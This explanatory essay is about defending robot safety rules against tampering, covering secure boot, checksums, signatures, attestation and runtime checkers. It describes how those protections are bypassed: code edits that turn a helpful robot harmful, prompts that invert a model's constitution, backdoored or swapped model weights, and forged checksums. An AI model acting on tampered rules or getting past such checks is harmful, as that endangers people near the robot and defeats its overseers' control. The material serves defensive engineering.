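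Attackers can falsify images too. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* describes an attacker who edits warning signs out of a robot's camera images so that the robot enters a dangerous area. One possible defence it lists is authenticated sensing, which lets the robot verify where its sensor data came from. If the camera digitally signs every image, a device spliced into the cable cannot alter the images unnoticed. But the camera would also sign an image of a photograph that somebody held in front of the lens. A second sensor of a different type makes that trick harder. For example, Parma and colleagues checked the person's position with a sensor that includes radar, which a photograph of an empty room would not fool.

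### An ethical robot with one changed line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield tested how easily someone could make a robot designed to help people work against them. They put two 60-centimetre humanoid Nao robots in an arena where two positions served as buttons, one bringing a reward and the other a penalty. A red Nao stood in for a person who did not know which button was which, while a blue Nao had that information. The blue Nao also ran an "ethical layer", software that evaluates possible actions and can override the robot's current behaviour.

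About once a second, the layer considered five actions. The blue robot could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. The layer worked out which button the "person" was heading for from the direction of movement, and predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that the "person" would go wherever the blue robot pointed. It then scored each outcome with the formula:

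q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, someone 25 centimetres away 0.5, and someone a metre away more than 0.99. The layer calculated one score for the "person" and another for the blue robot. If the best and worst actions differed in score by more than 0.2, it enforced the best one.

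In the first experiment, each action's total was the "person's" score. When the "person" headed for the wrong button, doing nothing would give a score of about 0.08 and pointing to the right button a score close to 1, so the blue robot waved its arms and pointed. When the "person" was already heading for the right button, the robot did not interfere.

For the second experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield changed the line of code that set the total so that it used the blue robot's own score. The blue robot then went to the rewarded button itself, whatever the "person" did. For the third, they set the total to the negative of the "person's" score. The blue robot then pointed to the wrong button when the "person" was going the right way, and did nothing when the "person" was already making a mistake.

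Write-protecting that line would prevent both changes, but an intruder could get the third result in other ways. If someone swaps the labels that mark the right and wrong buttons, the original formula gives its highest scores for sending the "person" to the penalty. If someone reverses the assumption that people go where the robot points, the robot will point to the wrong button because the layer predicts that this will send the "person" to the right one. The layer also got everyone's position from an overhead camera system, so false tracking data could cause errors in its predictions of where the "person" was going. And because a desktop computer controlled the robots over Wi-Fi, an intruder on that link might replace a command after the layer had approved it. A maker would have to protect the labels, the prediction code, the tracking data and the route to the motors as well as the scoring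 line.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude more broadly that a robot able to work out what is good for people can use the same ability to hurt them. Simple limits carry less of this risk, because removing a speed limit makes a robot faster but does not give it any knowledge of what people want to avoid. Vanderelst and Winfield also consider making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and disabling any robot that fails the check, but they doubt that this would deter determined designers or hackers.

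The experiments were simple, with two buttons and a "person" programmed to follow the robot's advice. They show how easy the reversal is when one line of code defines what counts as good. A neural network has no such line, so an attacker would probably have to retrain it or change its instructions.

### Rules in ordinary language

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put in an AI model's prompt, as OpenMind does with its version of Asimov's laws. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that roboticists in 2009 dismissed building Asimov's laws into robots because nobody could program rules written in English. Language models can now read such rules, and Sermanet and colleagues measured how well the models apply them.

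The ASIMOV Benchmark describes situations based on US hospital injury reports, ethical dilemmas and edited images of homes and offices. A typical question gives the model a scene and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on, and asks whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements. It therefore measures how well a model recognises bad instructions, but a robot using a high-scoring model could still injure someone while carrying out a good one.

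With the best constitution, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84.3%, the average of 87.7% under normal conditions and 80.9% in an "adversary" mode, where the model was prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. Without a constitution, it scored 83.6% and 33.6%. The constitution added only about four percentage points in normal use, but about 47 when somebody had tampered with the model's instructions. The second comparison overstates the constitution's benefit, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, because the model without one was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, and the adversary prompt reversed the meaning of that question.

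Even in normal use, the best version's answers differed from people's on about one in eight questions. In a live demonstration, a model with a constitution flagged the cutting of a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they would still need accurate information about the scene. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told, in text alone, to deliver the cake on its back, when the package is actually a bomb. No constitution would let the robot detect the bomb without a trustworthy way to examine the package.

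One short constitution, based on the idea of a good person, scored 88.8% in normal use but only 61.3% in adversary mode, because it relied on the model's own judgment of what is good. Longer and more specific constitutions tended to hold up better. Sermanet and colleagues give "Do not exit the fenced area" as an example of a rule that a model can apply without judging what is good or bad. A circuit could also enforce that rule by comparing the robot's position with the fence line.

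## Write-protected memory for the rules

Someone who breaks into a robot's computer can change a safety rule stored in an ordinary file. Write-protected memory is meant to prevent this. Engineers can build it in several ways, which differ in what someone must do to change the contents.

### Four ways to lock memory

The strongest protection comes from read-only memory whose contents are part of the chip's wiring. The factory forms each bit as a connection that is either present or absent, so software cannot change it. To change a speed limit stored this way, somebody would have to replace the chip or alter its microscopic wires with laboratory equipment.

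One-time programmable memory starts out blank, and the robot's maker fills it in by blowing tiny fuses. Blowing a fuse permanently changes a bit from 0 to 1, but someone may still be able to blow the remaining fuses. Some robots use NVIDIA's Jetson computers, and the company's guide for them, *Secure Boot*, gives the example of a stored 1. It can become 3 or 5 but never 4, because 4 would require the bit that is already 1 to return to 0.

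Blowing another fuse can only raise the stored number, which is dangerous if that number is a speed limit. A maker could solve this by storing the amount to subtract from a fixed maximum. Ten fuses can represent numbers up to 1,023, so the maker would store 773 for a limit of 250 millimetres per second, and each additional blown fuse would lower the limit. Jetson chips instead have a special fuse that blocks most further writing once the maker blows it, though some of the fuses meant for the device's maker stay writable.

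Software can normally rewrite flash memory, the kind used in phones and memory sticks, many times. Some flash chips have a write-protect pin. While a switch or a soldered wire holds this pin at the right voltage, the chip blocks all changes to its protected contents, including those attempted by an intruder on the network. This works only if the switch acts on the memory itself. The sliding tab on an SD card only signals the card reader, and a reader that ignores the tab can still write to the card.

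The weakest kind of protection is a lock that software sets. Early in start-up, trusted code locks part of the flash memory until the next restart. An intruder who breaks in later cannot write to that part. But each restart briefly unlocks it, and an intruder can change the contents by running their own code before the start-up code sets the lock again, or if the start-up code fails to set it.

| Type of memory | What would have to happen for a rule to change | How the maker could correct a mistake |
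|---|---|---|
| Contents in the chip's wiring | Someone replaces the chip or alters its wires | Replace the chip in every robot |
| One-time programmable fuses | Someone blows more fuses or replaces the chip | Blow more fuses, if the new value allows it |
| Flash with a physical lock | Someone moves the switch or rewires the pin | Have somebody unlock each robot and rewrite the rule |
| Flash locked until restart | Someone's code runs before the lock closes | Send an update and restart the robot |

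Makers often describe protected memory as "immutable". HCD iTC's *HCD0010*, a clarification of security requirements for printers and copiers, defines the word to mean that changes can't be made in the field through a mechanism the manufacturer intended. Memory can meet that definition even if an attacker finds another way to change it.

### Secure boot

A robot's software can take up many gigabytes and needs frequent updates, so makers do not put all of it in read-only memory. Instead, they fix a small piece of code permanently and use it to start a chain of checks on the rest. This is called secure boot. On a Jetson computer, it works roughly as follows:

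1. The power comes on, and the processor runs start-up code that is fixed in the chip. Nothing checks this code.
2. The start-up code reads the bootloader, a program that will load the operating system, from rewritable storage. The bootloader comes with a digital signature and the public key needed to check it.
3. The start-up code compares the key with a fingerprint in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature. If somebody has altered the bootloader, the signature is wrong and the bootloader does not run.
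4. The bootloader uses a separate set of keys to check the core of the operating system.
5. The operating system starts and loads the programs that run the robot.

The fixed code and the fingerprint in the fuses are the root of trust, on which every later check depends. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* bases a root of trust on immutability and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Verification matters because immutability alone would preserve any mistakes in the code.

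Attackers have good reason to target the early links in the start-up chain, since code that runs first can interfere with everything after it. In *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*, Regenscheid calls unauthorised changes to start-up firmware a significant threat because of the firmware's privileged position. Shah points out that a robot sets up its calibration and configuration as it starts, so tampering with that process could cause erratic movements or an unsafe starting position.

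Secure boot protects a robot only if the maker turns it on. On a Jetson, the maker has to generate the keys, blow the fuses, and then separately enable the bootloader's check of the operating system. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of humanoid security, reports that humanoids mostly use unsigned firmware. It also describes how Quarta and colleagues installed malicious firmware on an industrial robot's handheld control unit, which did not require a signature. The firmware survived restarts and could show the operator false information about what the robot was doing.

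### Why the AI model needs its own check

Secure boot can succeed on a robot even if somebody has replaced its AI model. The model's learned weights are usually in a large data file that a program opens after the operating system has started, when the chain of checks has already ended. An intruder could leave every program untouched and replace this file with one whose weights make the robot move faster near people. Feng and colleagues therefore call for a separate check of the weights before the robot uses them.

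The program that loads the model could do this by checking the maker's signature on the file and refusing to continue if the signature is wrong. Secure boot still matters, because an intruder who can change the loading program can also remove its check. Surve and colleagues recommend signing AI models as well as firmware, and using Linux features that block unsigned files.

Even then, the check covers only the file. To run the model, the robot copies the weights into working memory, where they may stay for days, and an intruder could alter that copy. Surve and colleagues suggest repeatedly comparing important values in working memory with a signed original and stopping the robot if they differ. Comparing a few dozen control settings is easy, but comparing billions of model weights takes much longer.

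A correct signature also doesn't show that a model is safe. If the maker signs a model that contains a hidden backdoor, the robot will accept it.

### Mistakes that nobody can repair

Fixing a rule in memory protects it from corruption, but the more firmly a maker fixes it, the harder it is to correct. If a maker permanently stored the 1.01-metre separation distance from the earlier example, the robot would go on using it even after its brakes had worn and it needed more room. Many devices already have this problem. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that firmware is often permanent, so a device may rarely or never receive a firmware update.

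In 2018, security researchers published a flaw in the fixed start-up code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw let someone with physical access run unapproved software despite secure boot. NVIDIA could correct the code in chips that had not yet left the factory, but no software update could repair it in consoles that people already owned. NVIDIA also used the Tegra X1 in the Jetson TX1, a computer board for robots and other machines. According to NVIDIA, that board's root of trust is also start-up code fixed in the chip.

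In 2019 a researcher published "checkm8", a flaw in the fixed start-up code of several generations of iPhone, and Apple could not fix it in phones already sold. In both cases the write protection worked, but the flaws had been in the code since the chips were made, and the protection prevented anyone from fixing them. Both attacks required a cable connected to the device, so they were of little use to a remote intruder, but a robot's owner or a thief could easily connect one.

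Universal Robots was recently able to repair a serious flaw because its software was replaceable. The company's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs its robot arms. Anyone who could reach the software's Dashboard Server, which accepts commands over a network, could run their own commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. In May 2026 the company released a corrected version, 5.25.1, and urged all customers to install it as soon as possible.

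Only robots with the Dashboard Server switched on were at risk, and company firewalls typically block direct access from the internet. When the advisory came out, nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw. But if PolyScope had been in read-only memory, the only remedies would have been to switch off the Dashboard Server or restrict who could reach it. A factory that needed the server would have had to rely on its network security for the life of the robot.

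Safety rules don't all need to be easy to change. PolyScope is a large program that handles network messages, so it has far more places for a mistake than a circuit that compares a speed with a fixed limit. The best candidates for permanent storage are small, simple rules that are unlikely to need changing, such as a maximum speed. But even a small program can contain a serious flaw, as the Tegra X1 shows.

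### A fixed key and replaceable rules

The usual compromise is to make the signature check permanent but let the maker replace the rules. The start-up code and the fingerprint of the maker's key cannot be changed. The rules are in rewritable memory, and the robot accepts a new set only if the maker has signed it. If the separation distance turns out to be too short, the maker signs a corrected version and sends it to every robot. The robot rejects a more dangerous version written by an intruder, because the intruder cannot sign it.

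However, the intruder could reinstall an old version. Suppose version 7 of the rules contains the short distance and version 8 corrects it. The maker signed both, so version 7 still passes the signature check. The robot also needs a record of which versions are too old to accept, and the intruder must not be able to reset it.

NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes a counter that uses fuses for this purpose. Each piece of software has a version number, and the fuses hold another number that can only go up. The computer compares the two during start-up. In the example, the robot would raise the number in its fuses to 8 after the update and would no longer run version 7. NVIDIA calls the method "ratcheting", after the ratchet, which turns in only one direction.

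The counter eventually runs out, and how soon depends on where the maker blows the fuses. NVIDIA sets some version numbers on the production line, where N fuses can represent any number from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1, so eight fuses give 256 possible values. A robot already in use cannot count through those values in order, because going from 1 to 2 would mean restoring a blown fuse. Every increase has to blow at least one more fuse, so eight fuses allow at most eight increases. After the last one, the maker can still send updates but can no longer block the versions they replace, so it makes sense to save the fuses for updates that fix serious flaws.

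A counter can also stop an owner from going back to older rules when there is good reason to. If version 8 makes the robot stop every few seconds, the owner cannot return to version 7 once the counter has advanced. The maker would have to release the old rules again as version 9, with the distance corrected.

The signing key is then the main weakness, since anyone who steals it can issue new rules. The latest Jetson computers, the Thor series, accept any of 16 signing keys, and the maker can cancel 15 of them. If a thief copies one of these, the maker can cancel it and sign with another. Nobody can cancel the last key, so the maker has to guard it especially well.

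A maker can also combine permanent and replaceable limits. The fuses might store a maximum speed of 1,000 millimetres per second, while a signed file sets a working limit of 250. The maker can adjust the working limit as it learns how people use the robot. If the circuit always applies the lower of the two limits, a thief with the signing key could raise the speed to 1,000 but no further.

### The key switch in the Triton attack

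In 2017, intruders used malware usually called Triton to reprogram safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon, monitored the plant separately from the computers that ran it and could shut it down in an emergency. A physical key switch on the controllers allowed reprogramming in the "PROGRAM" position and blocked it in the "RUN" and "REMOTE" positions. ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial security, calls the malware HatMan. Its advisory *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) states that the malware needed the key to be in "PROGRAM".

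The key was in that position during the attack, and Automation World's *Transparency, Collaboration Required to Fight Cyber Threats* attributes this to human error. But leaving the key in "RUN" permanently is rarely practical, according to ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), because many plants change often enough to need their safety controllers reprogrammed fairly frequently.

The controllers also had a permanent copy of their firmware in memory that the intruders could not rewrite, but Triton altered the copy running in working memory. ICS-CERT found that the changes appeared to last only there, so a restart would probably have removed them. However, a plant may run for months without restarting its safety controllers. Once Triton was installed, turning the key back would not have locked the intruders out, because they could send Triton commands whatever the key's position.

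The attack failed partly because of the intruders' mistakes. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in Triton caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. In *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues trace the shutdown to a failed check of the controllers' code. They also report that the plant's support team did not at first recognise the problem as an attack, and that the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures.

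Triton did no physical damage, and disabling a safety controller does not by itself make a working plant dangerous. ICS-CERT was concerned that someone could disable the safety controllers and disrupt the plant at the same time. In a robot, the equivalent would be to remove the speed limit and then command the arm to move too fast.

A physical lock works only if people close it, and they can easily forget when the machine runs equally well with the lock open. ICS-CERT recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in "PROGRAM", and the FBI recommends regular audits of the keys. A robot's designer could go further and cut power to the motors while the memory is unlocked, so that anyone who left the lock open would notice as soon as they asked the robot to do something. This would be costly in a plant that has to run continuously, but a household robot can stand still for a few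 minutes during an update.

### When the processor ignores the memory

Write-protected memory keeps a rule from being changed, but another part has to read the rule and act on it. Suppose a robot's read-only memory limits the elbow to 180 degrees per second, and the main controller compares the elbow's speed with that number. An intruder who takes over the main controller can delete the comparison without changing the memory. An owner can replace the whole computer with one that never reads the memory. Inspecting the memory would not reveal either change, because it would still hold the correct limit.

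The processor can also receive the wrong number from memory that nobody has changed. Feng and colleagues describe attacks in which laser pulses alter data while a chip reads it from flash. They also warn about debug ports, which engineers use to test and repair circuit boards. If the maker leaves one unprotected, someone with access to the board may be able to pause the processor, change the motors' limits or bypass secure boot. A root of trust can check firmware but cannot show that the chip itself is free of malicious circuits, so it doesn't rule out tampering by a supplier.

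A manufacturer can make the rule harder to ignore by putting the memory and the comparison in a separate safety controller that can cut power to the motors. The main controller then contains no comparison for an intruder to delete, and replacing it leaves the limit in force. An owner with tools and enough time could still replace the safety controller or connect the motor drives directly to the battery. The elbow could then move at any speed the motor allowed, even though the limit of 180 would still be intact in memory.

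## Checksums and signatures that show whether the rules have changed

Robots usually keep their speed limits and safety planes in rewritable memory, because somebody has to adjust these settings when a factory fits an arm with a longer tool or moves the workbench. An integrity check can reveal a change to that memory, but it doesn't prevent one. It calculates a short value from the settings and compares it with a reference value that somebody recorded after approving them.

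### How a checksum works

The simplest checksum is a sum of the stored settings. Suppose a robot stores four limits, 25, 15, 40 and 60, which add up to 140. It stores that total alongside the limits, adds them up again each time it starts, and does not move if the result is different. If a fault changes the first limit, its top speed, from 25 to 57 centimetres per second, the sum rises to 172 and the robot stays still.

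A sum misses many other changes. The settings 50, 15, 40 and 35 also add up to 140, although the top speed has doubled. Swapping two of the settings doesn't affect the sum either.

A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, is a better checksum than a simple sum. It treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and keeps only the remainder. Ordinary division shows the idea. Written side by side, the original settings make 25154060, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 97. The altered settings make 50154035, which leaves 88, so the robot would detect the change.

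A CRC suits electronics because faults often flip one bit or damage a few neighbouring ones. A well-chosen CRC of n bits catches any damage confined to n neighbouring bits, including a single flipped bit like the one that turned a limit of 250 millimetres per second into 762. If the damage is more widespread and effectively random, an ideal check of n bits misses it with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, because only one of the 2ⁿ possible values matches the reference.

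The last column of the table imagines 10,000 robots, each of which suffers random damage to its settings once a year.

| Length of the check | Chance that random damage escapes | Undetected cases among the 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 in 256 | About 39 a year |
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | About one every six and a half years |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4,294,967,296 | About one every 430,000 years |

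### The codes on today's robots

Universal Robots' arms display a checksum of their safety settings in the corner of the operator's screen. According to the *UR5 User Manual* (2020), installers should add a warning to the operators' instructions to check that the safety settings are as expected before working near the robot, for example by looking at the checksum. Operators need a known value to compare it with, and the security company IOActive notes that installers commonly write the current checksum on the hardware.

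The code used to be four characters on a coloured background. A user in the forum thread *Safety Checksum icon* explains that the characters were the first four hexadecimal digits of the checksum, and the remaining digits set the colour. Each hexadecimal digit represents four bits, so an operator who compared only the characters was checking 16 bits. Madsen writes in *Release of PolyScope 5.12 with PROFIsafe* that the company then lengthened the code to eight characters, although older installations keep the short one until somebody changes their safety settings.

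According to Universal Robots' *PolyScope X Software Handbook* (2026), the checksum changes "if and only if" the safety configuration changes. Eight hexadecimal characters can't strictly guarantee this, because they allow only about 4.3 billion codes, while six joint speed limits with 100 possible values each already allow a trillion combinations. Many combinations must therefore share a code, though an accidental match is still extremely unlikely.

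The robot itself also compares two checksums of the configuration, one from the safety system and one from the PolyScope software. Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system* lists the errors that appear if the two differ. This comparison catches a damaged file or a failed update without relying on an operator to notice.

MiR, which makes mobile robots, publishes the reference values itself. For the MiR250, MiR's *Safety configuration file* gives five checksums, one for the safety controller and two for each of the front and rear laser scanners. MiR lists seven for its MiR1200 Pallet Jack, which has a third scanner. To verify a robot's checksums, a technician connects to its network, opens SICK's Safety Designer program and reads the current values. If only the rear scanner's values differ from the published ones, the technician knows to examine that scanner. However, the published values show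 only whether the settings are still the factory's. If a warehouse adjusts the scanners to fit its narrow aisles, the values will differ even though the settings are right for that site.

ABB makes the checksum part of a formal approval. According to ABB's *Product manual* (2023) for the CRB 1100 arm, a technician validates each safety function and signs a report that lists every setting, shows the safety zones from above and includes the checksum. The technician then marks the configuration as validated, and the person responsible for safety approves and locks it. An inspector can later compare the robot's checksum with the one in the signed report. However, the robot can still run automatically with an unlocked configuration and only produces a warning.

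A checksum mismatch shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. In the forum thread *UR5e Safety Configuration*, a user reports that an arm's checksum went from DDDD DDDD to 5894 B181 within a month, and that setting the robot up as closely as possible to how it was before did not restore the old checksum. Another user replied that DDDD DDDD looked like the default on a robot whose safety settings nobody had ever configured, which would make the old checksum more worrying than the new one.

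The code can also change when every limit stays the same. Universal Robots describes an upgrade that alters how an arm exchanges safety signals with a factory controller. The upgrade modifies no safety parameters but still changes the checksum, so a certified safety officer has to authorise it. In *Does rewriting the Safety of Safemove without applying any changes alter the checksum?*, a user on ABB's forum cites a company representative as saying that the checksum includes the time of saving. According to *Safety Configuration Identifier (SCID)*, the drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE keeps the time stamp separate from the checksum. This makes it easier to tell whether somebody changed a limit or just saved the same ones again. If harmless updates often produce a new code, people may start to approve new codes without checking the settings.

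A matching code doesn't show whether equipment outside the calculation has changed. A reply in *Get safety configuration unique identifier via script* confirms that a Universal Robots arm does not read the settings of an external laser scanner. Somebody could shrink the scanner's monitored area from two metres to 20 centimetres without changing the arm's checksum.

### Changes made on purpose

A CRC does not protect against someone who changes the rules deliberately. Its formula is public and uses no secret, so an intruder who changes the settings can also calculate the new checksum and store it as the reference. A reference on a label outside the robot is harder to replace, but the intruder could still look for different settings that produce the same CRC, which CRCs are not designed to prevent. Similarly, if the checksum is a simple sum, the settings 50, 15, 40 and 35 can replace any others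 that add up to 140 without changing it.

IOActive reported in 2017 that an intruder could alter the safety settings on a Universal Robots arm without the checksum revealing the change. A company spokesman replied that Universal Robots knew of the report, monitored any potential vulnerability and put its products through "rigorous safety certification", according to Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017). SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reported at the time that Universal Robots had not yet fixed the flaws, but that Rethink Robotics had fixed those IOActive found in its robots. Universal Robots now asks researchers who think they have found a way to affect a safety function to stop testing and report it immediately, and it gives these reports its highest priority.

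Cryptography offers three stronger checks. A cryptographic hash works like a checksum, but nobody can feasibly find other data that produces the same result. SHA-256, a widely used hash, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing the toy robot's top speed from 25 to 26 would change about half of those bits. A maker who shortened the hash to eight characters to fit a screen would keep only 32 bits and lose most of the protection. A computer trying a million possibilities per second could make as many attempts as there are 32-bit codes in about 72 minutes. The full hash takes 64 characters, and few operators would compare all of them before each shift, so a machine should do the comparison.

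Anyone can calculate a hash, so a hash reveals tampering with the rules only if the reference hash is stored where an intruder cannot change it, such as in a chip's fuses or on another computer. If the robot keeps the reference hash in the same file as the rules, an intruder who changes the rules can also replace the hash.

A keyed authentication code is calculated from the rules and a secret key. The robot can store the code next to the rules, because an intruder without the key cannot calculate a valid code for changed rules. But the robot needs the same key to check the code, so anyone who extracts the key can approve their own rules. If a maker puts one key in 5,000 robots, anyone who extracts it from one can forge rules for all of them. If each robot has its own key, a stolen key works only on the robot it came from.

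A digital signature does not require the maker and the robot to share a secret. The maker signs the rules with a secret key that never has to leave the maker's premises, and each robot checks the signature with a public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so a thief who copied everything in the robot still could not sign new rules. The maker must also stop intruders from replacing the public key with their own, so secure boot compares the key with a fingerprint stored in the fuses.

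| Method | What the robot uses to check the rules | What a match shows | What the maker has to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | A reference value | Accidental damage is unlikely | The reference, though this does not stop a deliberate match |
| Cryptographic hash | A reference fingerprint | These are the rules that somebody fingerprinted | The fingerprint, against replacement |
| Keyed authentication code | A code and a secret key | Somebody with the key approved these rules | The key in every robot, against theft |
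| Digital signature | A signature and a public key | The holder of the secret key approved these rules | The secret key against theft, and the robot's public key against replacement |

### Changes after the check

A valid signature covers only the stored rules, not the copy the robot loads into working memory. If a signed speed limit of 250 millimetres per second changes to 762 in that copy, the arm obeys the higher limit even though the signature remains valid. The Triton intruders also exploited this lack of protection for the copy in working memory.

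The repeated checks that Surve and colleagues suggest would narrow the gap more if the robot made them more often. If the checks are a tenth of a second apart, an arm moving at one metre per second travels at most 10 centimetres before the robot detects a change. If they are ten minutes apart, the arm could strike somebody many times before the next check.

The robot also has to use the same copy of the limits that it checked. If it checks a file on a storage chip and then reads the file again to load the limits, a tampered chip could supply the genuine file the first time and a different one the second. It is safer to copy the limits into memory that the main controller cannot write to, and then check that copy.

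To detect accidental changes, a designer can store each limit twice, the second time with every bit flipped. In 16 bits, 250 becomes 65,285, and the two numbers should always add up to 65,535. A fault is unlikely to alter both in a way that preserves the total. An intruder who can write to both could easily preserve it, so this method can supplement a signature but not replace one.

### A faithful copy of a bad rule

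Every check described so far compares the rules with a reference, and the reference may be wrong. If an engineer types 2,500 instead of 250 and then approves the settings, the checksum, hash and signature will all match the dangerous limit. The robot would also treat an unauthorised correction as tampering.

People can catch such a mistake only by looking at the rules themselves. According to Universal Robots, whoever changes the UR5's safety settings has to inspect the new values before applying them. ABB's signed report serves the same purpose if the technician tests each function before signing. For one of its factory safety controllers, ABB lets engineers skip the manual checks if the checksum matches that of a previously validated checklist. This is sensible when the first validation was sound, but any error it missed will go undetected in every later inspection too.

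A rule can also become wrong without changing. If a factory moves a walkway closer to the arm, the old safety planes may let the arm reach into it, but the operator will see the same checksum because it covers only the robot's settings. Somebody therefore has to repeat the risk assessment when the surroundings change.

### Robots that report on themselves

An intruder who controls the software that draws a robot's screen could make it show the operator the approved checksum, whatever the real settings are. Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility* describes a product that lets external hardware monitor an arm's checksum, so nobody has to remember to look. But if the hardware gets the checksum from software an intruder controls, the intruder can still choose what it receives. In the forum thread *Safety Checksum*, a user warns that reading the stored checksum from a Universal Robots arm is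 not safety-rated, which means that nobody should rely on it to protect people.

A robot can display its own state incorrectly even when nobody has attacked it. Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (March 2026) warned that some versions of its software listed certain network services as disabled while they were running. Some of those services also accepted remote commands while a person was controlling the robot from nearby, when it should have rejected them. An operator who checked the screen could therefore have wrongly concluded that nobody else was able to move the arm. The hazard arose only if somebody had opened network ports that are closed by default, and customers had reported no incidents. The company found the fault in its own tests and corrected it in version 5.25.1.

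Attestation reduces this reliance on the robot's main software. It provides an outside party with signed evidence of what the robot is running, and the evidence comes from a security chip or a protected part of the processor. It typically works as follows:

1. As the robot starts, each program calculates a hash of the next program before running it and sends the result to the security chip. The robot can send a hash of its safety rules in the same way.
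2. The chip combines each new hash with its existing record. If Rₙ is the record after n steps, Mₙ is the latest hash and H is the hash function, then Rₙ = H(Rₙ₋₁, Mₙ). Software can add to this record, but it cannot restore an earlier value without restarting the robot.
3. The outside party, such as a factory's server, sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the record together with the random number, using a secret key that the robot's other software cannot read.
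5. The server checks the signature and compares the record with the value it expects for approved software and rules.

A tampered program cannot hide its own hash, because an earlier program calculates it and sends it to the chip before the tampered program runs. The random number prevents an intruder from recording a good answer and sending it again later. If every robot's chip has its own key and the server knows which key belongs to which robot, a tampered robot also cannot pass off an intact robot's answer as its own.

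The evidence still depends on the first program in the chain. Nothing checks that program, so it needs the same protection as the fixed code that begins secure boot. Attestation can also miss a change made after start-up. If an intruder takes over a program that is already running, the record still contains the hash of the original. To detect this, the server would have to request fresh measurements of working memory from a part of the robot that the intruder did not control. The server's operator also has to add a new expected value after each legitimate update, or the server will reject robots running the maker's latest software.

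### A server that approves the rules

Attestation only informs the server, so another mechanism has to stop a robot that fails. Vanderelst and Winfield, who made a helpful robot harmful by changing one line of code, think a server could feasibly disable any robot whose rules it cannot authenticate, but they do not work out a design.

Such a robot would need to send its server's answer to a separate safety controller, because an intruder in the main controller could ignore a refusal or invent an approval. The server could sign each approval and include a random number from the safety controller, so that nobody could forge an approval or reuse an old one. With attestation, the server would detect the changed line in the Nao experiments. It would detect swapped labels or an altered prediction only if the fingerprint also covered those parts of the software.

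Unlike a reference value inside the robot, a server lets its operator withdraw approval from every connected robot at once, without blowing fuses or visiting any of them, if a set of rules turns out to be dangerous. This also makes the server a valuable target, because an intruder who took it over could approve dangerous rules across the whole fleet or disable every robot in it.

Vanderelst and Winfield do not discuss what happens when the robot loses its connection. If the robot carries on without an answer, an intruder who changes its rules can avoid the check by blocking the signal. If it stops immediately, jamming or poor reception can stop it, as with the "live" signal considered for Deshapriya's chip. A server that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, and all the robots that depend on it would stop together. An arm holding an empty cup can safely stop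 at any time, but a robot helping a patient out of bed may need to finish the movement first.

A compromise is an approval that expires, like the daily permission in Wilkins's kill box. If each approval lasts an hour and the robot renews it every ten minutes, the robot can keep working through any interruption of less than 50 minutes. But an intruder who changes the rules just after a renewal and then blocks the connection has up to an hour before the robot stops. The safety controller would also need its own clock, because an intruder who could turn the clock back could extend an approval indefinitely.

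Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that a server would deter determined people. That is hard to dispute for designers, who can build a robot that never contacts the server. It is less convincing for remote hackers, who could not produce a valid answer without the key in the security chip, or overrule a safety controller that had its own connection to the motors' power. A hacker with physical access to the robot could disconnect that controller and would then not need the server's approval.

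## A separate checker between the robot's AI and its motors

Signatures and attestation can show that a robot's rules are intact, but another component still has to apply those rules to each movement. A separate checker does this on its own hardware, so an intruder in the main controller cannot simply delete the check. The main controller only proposes a command, and the checker passes it on, alters it or replaces it with a safer one.

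The checker can be much simpler than the controller, because recognising a dangerous movement is often easier than planning a useful one.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of pairing a complex controller with a simple one goes back to the 1990s, when the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture. They wanted to upgrade the control software of running machines without having to trust the new version. The complex controller performs better than the simple one, which engineers understand thoroughly, but nobody has proved the complex one safe. A small decision program monitors the machine and hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

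In a 2001 article, Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. The plane had a sophisticated main flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha wrote that the plane should stay within the conditions the backup could handle. Engineers now use the general term "runtime assurance" for this kind of protection.

The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall at speed v, and the simple controller only brakes, at a rate b. The decision program checks the robot every T seconds. At worst, the complex controller accelerates at the robot's maximum rate, a, until the next check. The robot then covers vT + ½aT² and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which it still has to brake. The complex controller may therefore keep control only while the distance d to the wall satisfies:

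d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

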